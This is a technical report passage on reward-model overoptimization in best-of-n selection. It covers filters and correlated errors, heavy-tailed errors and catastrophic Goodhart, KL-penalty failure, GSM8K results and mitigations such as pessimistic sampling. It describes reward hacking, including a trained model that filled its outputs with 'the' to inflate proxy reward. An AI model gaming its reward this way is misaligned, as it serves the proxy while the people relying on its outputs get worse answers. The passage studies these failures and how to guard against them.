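All of this assumes normal errors. If 1,600 answers were equally good, normal errors would make the winner's score too high by 3.4 standard deviations on average. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) cites a classical upper limit on this average for independent errors that follow the same distribution, whatever its shape. For 1,600 answers, that limit is 28 standard deviations. The next section examines errors with heavier tails.

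### A filter unrelated to quality

The first version of the filter uses a score unrelated to X or Z. Like the coin toss mentioned earlier, it leaves the winner on average as good as the best of 16 unfiltered answers, with a quality of 1.25.

The number of draws doesn't matter at all. If the filter passed 0.1% and the program drew 16,000 answers to compensate, the winner would still average 1.25. The designer pays for the extra draws in computation but not in overoptimization. For this filter the pool that counts is m. (These figures and those below assume the quota rule. In a fixed pool the number of survivors varies, which lowers the winner's average quality by about 0.01.)

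### A filter with errors of its own

Suppose instead that the filter score is X + W, where W is independent of the reward model's error. A second model trained on separate data might have nearly independent errors. The filter now raises the average quality of the answers before the reward model ranks them.

The average of the top 1% of a standard normal distribution is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion kept. Breeders call this average the selection intensity, and *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* identifies it with the inverse Mills ratio. Here the cut-off is 2.33 and the height is 0.0267, so the intensity is 2.67. The filter score has a standard deviation of √2, and on average half of its excess over the mean comes from quality, so survivors have an average quality of 2.67 × √2/2 = 1.88.

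The survivors also vary less in quality. Quality is the sum of F/2, which the filter score accounts for, and an independent remainder, each with a variance of 0.5. The survivors' filter scores are bunched just above the cut-off and have only 9.7% of their original variance. The variance of F/2 therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while that of the remainder stays at 0.5, so the total variance of quality drops from 1 to 0.55.

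A filter that is independent of the reward model's error leaves the variance of that error at 1. Quality made up half the variance of the proxy reward before the filter and makes up 0.55/1.55, or about 35%, afterwards. The reward model is therefore less informative about the answers that pass the filter.

The survivors' proxy rewards have a standard deviation of 1.24. The best of 16 scores 1.77 × 1.24 = 2.20 above their average, and 35% of this, or 0.78, is quality. Adding 0.78 to 1.88 gives 2.66. This calculation assumes the survivors' scores are normally distributed, but they are slightly right-skewed, and accounting for the skew raises the result to 2.67.

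Unfiltered best-of-1,600 reaches an average quality of only 2.39, so the filter improves the outcome for the same number of draws. The filtered winner nevertheless has a lower proxy reward, 4.09 against 4.77, because it is overrated by only 1.41 on average, compared with 2.39 for the unfiltered winner. The filter helps because it adds a second score with different errors. If the program ranked all 1,600 answers by F + S, which uses both scores fully, the winner's quality would average 2.75, so the hard cut-off loses little of the information.

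The error is larger than for the best of 16 unfiltered answers, though, at 1.41 compared with 1.25. The winner of an unfiltered pool of about 27 would be overrated by the same amount. The effective pool is therefore somewhat larger than m even when the two sets of errors are independent, because the survivors differ less in quality, so noise makes up more of the differences in their proxy reward.

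A stricter filter makes this only slightly worse. Even if all survivors had identical filter scores, the remainder would still have a variance of 0.5, so quality's share of the variance in the proxy reward can't fall below a third. The survivors' average quality also keeps rising as the filter gets stricter. If the program draws 16,000 answers, the winner's quality averages 3.15 with 16 survivors at p = 0.1% and 3.10 with 160 survivors at p = 1%. In this model, a larger pool helps either way.

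### Range restriction

Psychologists know the drop from 50% to 35% as range restriction. An admissions test predicts grades less well among admitted students than it would among all applicants, because admitted students have similar scores. According to the abstract of *Sign changes when correcting range restriction*, Pearson introduced the correction formulas in 1903, Lawley gave a general solution in 1943, and the formulas became widely used after Thorndike's work of 1949.

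The case that matters here is indirect restriction, in which selection uses one variable and the correlation of interest is between two others. Let v be the share of the filter score's variance that selection removes, 0.903 at p = 1%, and let ρ with two subscripts be a correlation before filtering. Among the survivors, the correlation between quality and proxy reward is

(ρ_XS − v ρ_XF ρ_SF) / √((1 − v ρ_XF²)(1 − v ρ_SF²)).

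With ρ_XS = ρ_XF = 0.71 and ρ_SF = 0.5, the correlation between X and S among survivors is 0.60. A developer who measures 0.71 on ordinary answers will therefore overestimate the reward model's accuracy on survivors. The restricted range alone produces this drop, so a measured 0.60 among survivors doesn't mean that the reward model makes larger errors on unusual answers.

According to *On the Effect of Range Restriction on Coefficient Estimation*, the formula requires linearity and equal variance, meaning that the other variables must be linearly related to the selection score, with the same scatter at every level. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, add that selection must depend on that score alone. They regard the case in which both the distribution and selection conditions fail as the most realistic.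 The normal model satisfies all of these conditions by construction. A word counter combined with a test suite probably does not, since neither need be linearly related to quality.

### A filter that repeats the reward model's errors

At the other extreme, the filter's error equals the reward model's error, W = Z. The two scores are then identical, as they would be if a designer used one reward model both to discard weak answers and to rank the rest. Discarding the bottom 99% of a fixed pool of 1,600 doesn't change which answer ranks first, so the result depends on the full pool size, N. The winner's quality and error both average 2.39.

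The problem is already present among the survivors before any ranking. Their average quality is 1.88, the same as with the independent filter, but they are also overrated by 1.88 on average. Quality and error were unrelated in the full pool, but among survivors their correlation is −0.82, because an answer of ordinary quality passes the cut-off only if its error is large, while an excellent one can pass with a small error.

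The same effect occurs in genetics. In simulations for *The infinitesimal model with dominance*, each pair of parents produced two offspring, and only the one with the higher trait value survived. Total genetic variation fell immediately, and the genes at different positions that contribute to the trait became negatively associated.

Selection by X + W always creates this negative correlation between quality and the filter's error. The correlation is equally strong, at −0.82, with an independent filter, but there it does no damage because W does not affect the ranking. It matters only to the extent that the reward model shares the filter's errors.

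### Partly shared errors

Real filters and reward models probably fall between these extremes, since two models trained on overlapping data will share some of their mistakes. Let r be the correlation between W and Z. For an answer with known scores F and S, the best estimate of quality is

E[X | F, S] = (F + S)/(3 + r).

When r = 0, this is a third of the sum, and when r = 1, the two scores are equal and it reduces to S/2. The formula also implies that gold reward keeps rising with the number of survivors m as long as r is above −1, because survivors with a higher S then have a higher average F and so higher average quality.

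How much the winner is overrated depends heavily on r. The next table gives the averages for 1,600 draws and 16 survivors, and the size of the unfiltered pool whose winner would be equally overrated.

| Correlation r between the two errors | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's quality | Winner's error | Unfiltered pool with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 0.49 | 2 to 3 |
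| 0 | 4.09 | 2.67 | 1.41 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 4.38 | 2.58 | 1.80 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 420 |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 4.77 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 1,600 |

The effective pool grows from just above m to N as the error correlation r rises from 0 to 1, and it is already four times as large at r = 0.25 as at r = 0. As r rises, quality falls but the proxy reward rises, so a designer who chose between filters by the proxy reward of their winners would pick the one whose errors correlate most with the reward model's.

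At r = 0.75, the answer that would have won without a filter passes the filter about 86% of the time, compared with 23% when the errors are independent. As a rough test, a filter that seldom rejects the answer the reward model scores highest in the whole pool is doing little to correct the reward model, unless the reward model is rarely wrong.

The negative row describes a filter that tends to reject the drafts the reward model overrates. For example, if the reward model overrates long invitations, a filter that tends to reject long drafts removes many of those with the largest errors. The effective pool then drops below the number of survivors.

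The middle rows of the table are corrected for the shape of the survivors' scores, because treating those scores as normal becomes less accurate when r is high. Without the correction, the values would be 2.66 instead of 2.67 at r = 0, 2.46 instead of 2.49 at r = 0.5, and 2.27 instead of 2.39 at r = 1. The survivors' filter scores start abruptly at the cut-off and fall off almost exponentially above it. When the reward model ranks by nearly the same score, the best of 16 lies 2.3 standard deviations above the survivors' average, rather than the 1.77 expected under a normal distribution. With independent errors, most of the variation in proxy reward comes from parts the filter didn't cut, which remain normal.

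Estimating r requires gold scores for a sample of answers drawn before the filter is applied. Filtering distorts this correlation as it does any other, so a true value of 0.5 is measured as 0.39 among the answers that pass.

### When ranking the survivors lowers quality

The steady rise also depends on the filter and the reward model having errors of the same size. Suppose instead that they share the same error, but it is twice as large in the reward model, so that F = X + Z and S = X + 2Z. For example, both might reward confident wording, with the reward model giving it double the weight. Without a filter, more draws still help, and the best of 1,600 has an average quality of 1.51.

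Two survivors with the same filter score now have the same X + Z, so the one with higher quality must have the smaller error. The reward model counts that error twice, so it gives the better answer the lower proxy reward. A survivor picked at random has an average quality of 1.88. The best of 16 by proxy reward has an average quality of about 1.5, although its proxy reward is almost 2 higher.

This is overoptimization in the full sense, and it occurs with normally distributed errors. The slope of quality against proxy reward has the same sign as Var(X) plus the covariance between X and the reward model's error. That sum is 1 + 0 = 1 before the filter and 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35 among the survivors, where the correlation between quality and proxy reward is −0.50, down from 0.45. *Sign changes when correcting range restriction* gives numerical examples of the reverse case, in which correcting for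 selection flips the sign of a measured correlation.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that such a reversal is impossible if quality and error are jointly normal, correlated or not, and quality has the larger variance. Quality then grows without limit as the proxy reward does, because a negative covariance between quality and error can't outweigh the variance of quality. The example doesn't meet this condition, since among survivors the reward model's error has a variance of 2.2 and quality has a variance of 0.55.

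The decline eventually reverses. In very large pools the winners have filter scores well above the cut-off, so the cut-off no longer affects them and the usual upward slope returns. With 160 survivors the winner averages about 1.8, and the winner matches a random choice among the answers that passed only when there are roughly 500 survivors, from a pool of 50,000.

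## What heavy-tailed reward-model error does in a large pool

In the previous section's normal model, a larger unfiltered pool always gave a better winner on average. That result depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. Very large errors are far more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a normal one, and the winner of a big enough pool can then be no better than a random answer, even when the reward model is fairly accurate on most answers.

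### Light and heavy tails

Imagine a graph with the size of an error on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the chance of exceeding it on the vertical axis. A normal distribution gives a curve that bends downwards ever more steeply, and an exponential distribution gives a straight line. The curve for a heavy-tailed distribution flattens out, so it ends up above every downward-sloping straight line. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define an error Z as heavy-tailed if

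e^(tz) · P(Z > z) → ∞ as z → ∞, for every t > 0.

The factor e^(tz) cancels an exponential decline at rate t. If the product of this factor and the tail probability grows without limit for every positive t, the tail declines more slowly than any exponential.

This section uses the example of an error Z with P(Z > z) = z^−3 for z ≥ 1. Errors above 5 are then about half as common as errors above 4. If the error were standard normal, errors above 5 would be about 110 times rarer than errors above 4.

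Among m answers, the expected number with an error above z is m·z^−3. This equals one when z is the cube root of m, so the largest error is typically around that size, which is 2.5 for 16 answers and 11.7 for 1,600. The best quality among m standard normal draws grows only like √(2 log m), which is 2.4 for 16 answers and 3.8 for 1,600. The largest error is therefore about the same size as the best quality with 16 answers, but three times as large with 1,600.

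Suppose the winner of a large pool has a proxy reward of 12. An answer of average quality needs an error of 12 to reach that score, which happens to 1 answer in 1,728. An answer with a quality of 4 needs an error of only 8, which happens to 1 in 512, but only about 1 answer in 32,000 is that good, so the combination occurs about once in 16 million answers. Almost every answer that scores this high therefore has ordinary quality and a very large error.

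The next table compares this error with the normal error from the previous section. In both cases, quality X is standard normal and independent of Z. The qualities in the table were calculated for this report and are for ranking without a filter.

| Answers ranked (m) | Growth of best quality, √(2 log m) | Growth of largest error, cube root of m | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed error | Winner's quality, normal error |
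|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 160 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 1,600 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 16,000 | 4.4 | 25.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

With heavy-tailed error, the winner's quality peaks at about 1.2 when the reward model ranks around 20 answers, then falls towards zero, the average of the unselected answers, as the pool grows. Proxy reward keeps rising, so this is overoptimization. Average quality is 1.4 for answers with a proxy reward of 4 but only 0.3 for those with a proxy reward of 12.

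An ordinary accuracy test would favour the wrong reward model. The heavy-tailed error has a standard deviation of 0.87, against 1 for the normal error, so its proxy reward has a correlation of 0.76 with quality instead of 0.71. (The heavy-tailed error averages 1.5 rather than zero, but adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the ranking.)

### The catastrophic Goodhart theorem

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the unselected average "catastrophic Goodhart". Two forum posts from 2023 contain an earlier version of the argument. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the idea, and *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives the proofs. Both treat selection as drawing a random answer from those whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, and analyze how average quality changes as t rises.

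The theorem has four assumptions:

- Quality X and error Z are independent.
- Quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. If the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of quality is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, t^p · P(X > t)/P(Z > t) goes to zero.

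When the conditions hold, E[X | X + Z ≥ t] approaches E[X] as t grows. Normally distributed quality with an error tail of z^−3 satisfies all of them.

The proof compares how likely answers of different quality are to pass a threshold. To pass a threshold of 12, an answer of quality 0 needs an error of at least 12, and one of quality 1 needs at least 11. If the probability of an error above z falls as z^−3, the better answer is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. This ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so passing becomes weaker evidence of quality. The rest of the proof shows that answers of extreme quality are too rare to change the average.

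Kwa and colleagues also prove that average quality can grow without limit as the threshold rises if the error has a light enough tail. The proof assumes that P(Z > t + 1)/P(Z > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors, and that quality is independent of the error and has no upper limit. If quality and error are both heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and selection still finds excellent answers when the tail of quality is sufficiently heavier.

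These threshold results carry over to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's proxy reward, the winner is a random draw from all the answers the model could give that score higher, so best-of-n is threshold selection with the runner-up's score as the threshold. As the pool grows, the runner-up's score rises without limit, and the winner's average quality approaches the same value as in the theorem.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for quality with an upper limit, such as the correctness of an answer. With independent normal errors, the winner's quality approaches the maximum as the pool grows. Quality levels off between the average and the maximum if the error has an exponential tail, and returns to the average if the tail is heavy.

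The return can be very slow. Simulations with up to 512 answers used Student-t errors, whose tails fall off roughly as z^−ν and so get lighter as ν increases. For ν between 2.5 and 6, quality clearly declined at every tested level of correlation between score and quality, though a higher correlation delayed and weakened the decline. With ν = 30, quality was still rising at 512 answers, although the theorem implies an eventual decline.

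Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation with pools of up to 65,536 candidates, giving quality twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal errors, quality kept rising as the pool grew. In five of six cases with lognormal or Student-t errors, it began to fall at pool sizes of around 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never raised quality significantly above average.

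### When error depends on quality

Both threshold theorems assume independence. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that, under this assumption, selection never makes the expected result worse than choosing at random. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called the assumption implausible because a proxy usually fails by behaving differently in unfamiliar situations. For example, a smiling face ordinarily indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of lifeless copies of faces.

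When error depends on quality, light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that selecting for high scores improves quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and only answers with quality between −1 and 1 have any error. That error is normal, with a mean of zero at every level of quality and a standard deviation of 2. It produces very high scores far more often than quality does, so almost all very high-scoring answers come from this middle range, and their average quality returns to zero.

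Best-of-n can also do worse than random selection. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that if errors are normally distributed and vary most among the worst answers, the winner's quality approaches that of the worst answers. In simulations with such errors, best-of-n did much worse than random selection. In one condition where quality declined, the reward model's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

Independent light-tailed errors can't produce the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues explain them by dependence between an answer's error and its quality. They suggest that answers with high errors may have features that people dislike. They also say that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavy-tailed errors.

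### Why the KL result is different

Developers who use reinforcement learning to train a language model on proxy reward usually subtract a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the answers on which the reward model is reliable. In their main theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, because policies can then achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

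The construction raises the probability of very high scores just enough to affect the average. Suppose the score has the tail z^−3. Only one answer in a billion scores above 1,000, and those answers average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original model, gains about 15 in average proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from that model. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is the same and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. When quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence cannot raise average quality appreciably above the original model's. This argument does not require error and quality to be independent.

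To produce the effect in training, the researchers used one reward model as the measure of quality and added a heavy-tailed bonus for how often a response used the word "the". They trained a billion-parameter model on the sum, the proxy reward, and adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a fixed KL divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its proxy reward exceeded a billion and it filled its responses with the word. The researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

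Best-of-n cannot produce such policies, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. The policy that returns answers scoring above 1,000 multiplies their probability by ten million. The KL divergence of best-of-n also depends on n, not on the size of the scores. The KL theorem therefore doesn't show that best-of-n fails, although the threshold theorem does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that when tails decline like exp(−z^θ) with θ below 1, the proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Such tails are heavy but lighter than any power law. The bound limits how extreme the winning score becomes, but the winner's quality can still return to the average.

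### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on the language model Pythia. They could observe only the total score, not the error. However, if the score is light-tailed, the error probably is too, because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the score heavy-tailed.

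They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. To judge the tails, they compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and used the Hill estimator. This estimator averages how far the largest values exceed a high cut-off on a logarithmic scale. As the cut-off rises, the estimate settles near one third for a tail of z^−3, but does not settle at a positive value for a light tail.

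The small model's scores looked normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were less clear. They included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 but fluctuated. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama texts because a language model is a more realistic source of answers than random tokens.

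Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimization method developed to find prompts that defeat safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain about 0.02 in average reward. Best-of-n would reach the same divergence with about 1.7 million answers, which would raise the reward by about five standard deviations if scores were normally distributed. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light-tailed error, but noted that they could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

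This evidence is also limited for best-of-n because the Llama texts began with random tokens and were not repeated responses to one prompt. In addition, 16,000 texts give little information about events rarer than one in several thousand.

Later studies have measured separately how good and bad answers score. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six recent reward models, across 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. In the combination they examined most closely, standard extreme-value distributions, which include both light-tailed and heavy-tailed families, fitted the scores reasonably well. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which is the condition mentioned earlier for a decline with normal scores.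 If the averages are μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong answers, and the standard deviations are σ_c and σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With averages 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this is about 260 answers.

Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved generated code. But pools of 32 answers can't show what would happen with 1,600. The researchers prove that a fault confined to the top 0.01% of scores can change the average quality of best-of-16 by at most 0.16% of the quality range, while for best-of-1,600 the limit is 15%.

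*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies the Hill estimator separately to each prompt and selects less aggressively when the estimated tail is heavy. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so a "heavy" tail there means that many answers score close to the maximum, not that a few errors are enormous.

The recent evidence therefore shows that overrated answers can dominate the top of the ranking even when the total score has a light tail, but it hasn't established that reward-model errors have a power-law tail.

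### What a filter does to the tail

Let h be the chance that a badly overrated answer passes the filter. A pool of N answers contains on average N·z^−3 errors above a high level z, and hN·z^−3 of them pass the filter. An unfiltered pool of hN answers would contain the same number, so the effective pool size for the largest errors is hN.

If passing the filter is unrelated to the reward model's error, h equals p and the effective pool is the 16 survivors, as with normal errors. If every badly overrated answer passes, the effective pool is all 1,600 candidates.

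| Chance that a badly overrated answer passes (h) | Effective pool for large errors (hN) | Share of survivors with an error above 5 | Chance that at least one of 16 survivors has such an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 1% | 16 | 0.8% | 12% |
| 10% | 160 | 8% | 74% |
| 100% | 1,600 | 80% | nearly 100% |

The figures assume 1,600 draws, p = 1% and an error tail of z^−3. An answer counts as badly overrated if its error is above 5. In the row for h = 10%, the filter rejects nine out of ten overrated answers but 99 out of 100 answers overall, so overrated answers are ten times as common among the survivors as in the original pool.

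In the invitation example, if the reward model gives absurdly high scores to very long drafts, the sixty-word limit removes those drafts and h is close to zero. If it gives those scores to repetitive text instead, a draft consisting of "14 March" written thirty times passes both the word counter and the string check. Few ordinary drafts pass both, so repetitive drafts like this one would make up a larger share of the pool after filtering.

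A filter that rejects most overrated answers only delays the problem until the pool is larger. Reducing h to a tenth of its value roughly halves the largest surviving error, but making the pool ten times as big brings that error back to its original size. To remove the tail, the filter must reject every answer whose error exceeds some level. The remaining errors are then bounded, and if they are still independent of quality, drawing more answers improves the winner again.

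A designer can estimate h by having people judge the highest-scoring answers from large unfiltered pools, then checking how many of the overrated ones pass the filter. If overrated answers pass more often than answers in general, the filter concentrates the reward model's worst errors. Judging only the answers that pass would show how many are overrated, but not whether the filter made overrated answers more common.

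### Capping the score

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues emphasize. Passing every score through a smooth, strictly increasing function that levels off at 1 bounds the reward but leaves the order unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same answer. In reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters, the same function would remove the incentive to seek enormous scores.

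A hard cap does change best-of-n, because it makes all scores above the cap equal, so the program must choose among them at random. In the heavy-tailed model, about one answer in ten reaches a cap of 3. A random choice from these answers has an average quality of 1.3, compared with 0.3 for the uncapped best of 1,600. With the cap, a larger pool neither lowers nor raises quality.

If the errors are normal, the cap lowers the winner's quality. When the same share of answers reach the cap, the winner's quality is again 1.3, whereas ranking all 1,600 answers without a cap would give 2.4. Kwa and colleagues describe a similar loss when true quality is heavy-tailed. For instance, an agent that trades stocks should account for rare huge gains and losses, and a cap would make it ignore them.

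With 16 survivors and a filter unrelated to error, quality averages 1.2 with or without the same cap of 3. The cap also helps little when the filter lets every badly overrated answer through. In that case, 80% of survivors have an error above 5, so nearly all the answers at the cap are overrated, and one picked at random from them is little better than average. A cap works only when most answers that reach it deserve a high score, but a good filter can remove overrated answers even when they are the majority.

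Another option is to limit how many answers the reward model ranks. Gui, Shao and colleagues chose limits on half of their data and tested them on the other half. For the six combinations in which high-scoring answers were worse than average, the limits raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with ranking all 32. In the heavy-tailed model, the best limit is about 20 answers. If a filter passes 1% of answers regardless of reward-model error, the pool can therefore hold about 2,000. The pool should be smaller if overrated answers pass more often than others.

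## Reward models choosing answers to mathematics problems

The calculations in the last two sections assumed a distribution for the reward model's errors. On mathematics problems with known solutions, researchers can observe those errors directly, because gold reward is whether the final answer is correct. Unlike the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment, this measure can't share the reward model's errors. But it covers only the final answer, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number counts as correct.

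Most of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of short grade-school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) introduced the dataset and reported that accuracy rose as a learned verifier chose among more answers, up to about 400, and then began to fall.

### Reward models that decline and reward models that don't

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drew about 20,000 answers to each GSM8K test problem from several small language models and calculated the accuracy of best-of-n by repeatedly resampling them. Ranking the answers with OASST, the smallest of their four reward models at 1.4 billion parameters, led to overoptimization, as accuracy rose at first and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. When OASST chose from 8,192 answers, its choice was correct less often than a single random answer for all four language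 models in the table.

| Language model | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma-based (2 billion) | Llama-based (3 billion) | ArmoRM (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

The figures are percentage changes in GSM8K accuracy relative to one random answer, so a fall of 12.1% would lower a model's accuracy from 50% to 44%. The standard errors for OASST are between 1.1 and 2.0.

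A positive figure at 8,192 answers doesn't rule out an earlier, higher peak. For some combinations of task and language model, though, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy rise throughout, which they say tends to happen with the reward model ArmoRM. They show why with a plot of one problem's answers, in which ArmoRM's highest score for an incorrect answer was lower than its highest for a correct one. It would therefore always choose a correct answer from a large enough pool.

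In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), accuracy on GSM8K declined as the pool grew for every reward model tested, and the decline appeared with far fewer answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the pools, which contained up to 512 answers. The main reward model, also called OASST, came from the same project but used a different underlying language model, DeBERTa. Accuracy with OASST peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. Two newer Skywork reward models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, performed worse than OASST and also declined.

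### Coverage and average error

Huang and colleagues explain the decline with two quantities. Let s(y) be the proxy reward of answer y and g(y) its gold reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first quantity is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's own answers:

ε² = average of (s(y) − g(y))² over answers drawn from π₀.

The second is the coverage coefficient, which measures how readily the language model produces good answers. It compares the model with a better policy π* that the selection is trying to match:

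C = average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over answers drawn from π*.

A high C means poor coverage. For a mathematics problem, π* can be the language model restricted to its correct answers. If the model solves the problem 5% of the time, each correct answer is 20 times as probable under π* as under the model, so C is 20.

Best-of-n can fall short of π* in two ways. The pool may contain no correct answer, which has a probability of at most e^(−n/C). Otherwise, the reward model may overrate an incorrect answer. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as probable as it was under the model, so the winner's average squared error is at most nε², and its average error is at most √(nε²). Leaving constant factors aside, once n is at least C the shortfall in gold reward is at most

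e^(−n/C) + √(nε²).

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. Suppose C is 20 and the reward model's typical error, ε, is 0.01. With 100 answers, the terms are 0.007 and 0.1. With 1,600, the first is almost zero and the second is 0.4. At 10,000, the second term reaches 1, the full range of the gold reward, and the bound guarantees nothing. If the typical error is 0.2, the second term reaches 1 at 25 answers.

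A weaker guarantee does not always mean worse answers, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow in proportion to √(nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. In these cases, the reward model's error is concentrated in answers that are likely to be selected. For example, a reward model might overrate one answer in 1,600 by 0.4 and score all others exactly. Its root-mean-square error would be only 0.01, and a test on a few hundred answers would probably miss the fault. But a pool of 1,600 has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, and if the overrated answers outscore all the others, best-of-n will select one of them.

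The same average error can be harmless if no score is wrong by more than 0.2. The winner is then within 0.4 of the best answer in the pool, however many answers the program draws. This holds even if the average squared error is as high as 0.04, 400 times the figure in the previous example.

The exponential term depends on π* raising the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. When π* favours a few answers much more strongly than others, the paper's guarantee replaces e^(−n/C) with C·log(1/ε)/n, which falls far more slowly as n grows. Even with the best n, the shortfall can then be on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves √(Cε²), which is proportional to ε. Huang and colleagues expect this difference to matter when graders check whole proofs instead of final answers.

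### The pessimistic sampler

In best-of-n, one number determines both how likely the pool is to contain a good answer and how strongly the reward model selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a sampler that has its own setting for the strength of selection, written τ here. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (s(y) − λ)/τ), choosing the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1.
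3. Go through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

For example, if five answers have scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and τ is 0.2, the cut-off that makes the weights average 1 is 0.47. The weights are then 2.67, 1.67, 0.67, 0 and 0, so the sampler's target probabilities for the top three answers are 53%, 33% and 13%. With τ at 0.04 or below, it would always return the top answer.

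No answer becomes more than about 1/τ times as probable as it was under the language model, regardless of N. A larger pool gives a better estimate of the cut-off and makes the sampler more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't strengthen the selection. The method is pessimistic in that it limits the effect of high scores in case they are wrong. With τ set to ε/√C and a large enough pool, the shortfall is of the order of √(Cε²), the best that any method can guarantee. Accuracy can still peak by chance at a small N and then fall, though not below the guaranteed level.

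On GSM8K with OASST, the pessimistic sampler ended between 0.3% and 5.2% above a single random answer for the four language models, whereas best-of-8,192 ended below it. With the more reliable ArmoRM, the sampler did worse than best-of-8,192 for all four, because pessimism discards useful information when high scores are accurate. The improvement was about one percentage point smaller for three of the models, but for Mistral-7B it fell from 63.7% to 53.2%.

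The comparison also favours the sampler, because Huang and colleagues chose the best τ for it but kept best-of-n at 8,192 answers. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well. They attribute the similar performance to the task, where answers are either right or wrong, so the exponential bound applies and plain best-of-n is already close to optimal. In practice, the sampler lets a designer use as many answers as the budget allows without searching for the best n, although τ still needs tuning. A later section covers using this sampler after a safety filter.

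### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

The pessimistic sampler limits selection by the same rule for every answer, even without a specific reason to distrust its score. Yu and colleagues call this overly conservative and propose caution, a method that lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar and then ranks all the answers as usual.

The method measures familiarity by training a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations after its first ten layers. This network trains on up to 5,000 ordinary, unlabeled answers from the language model. It predicts the activations well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for others, so its squared prediction error serves as a penalty. The final score is a weighted mix of the reward and this penalty. The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward, and the two can run in parallel.

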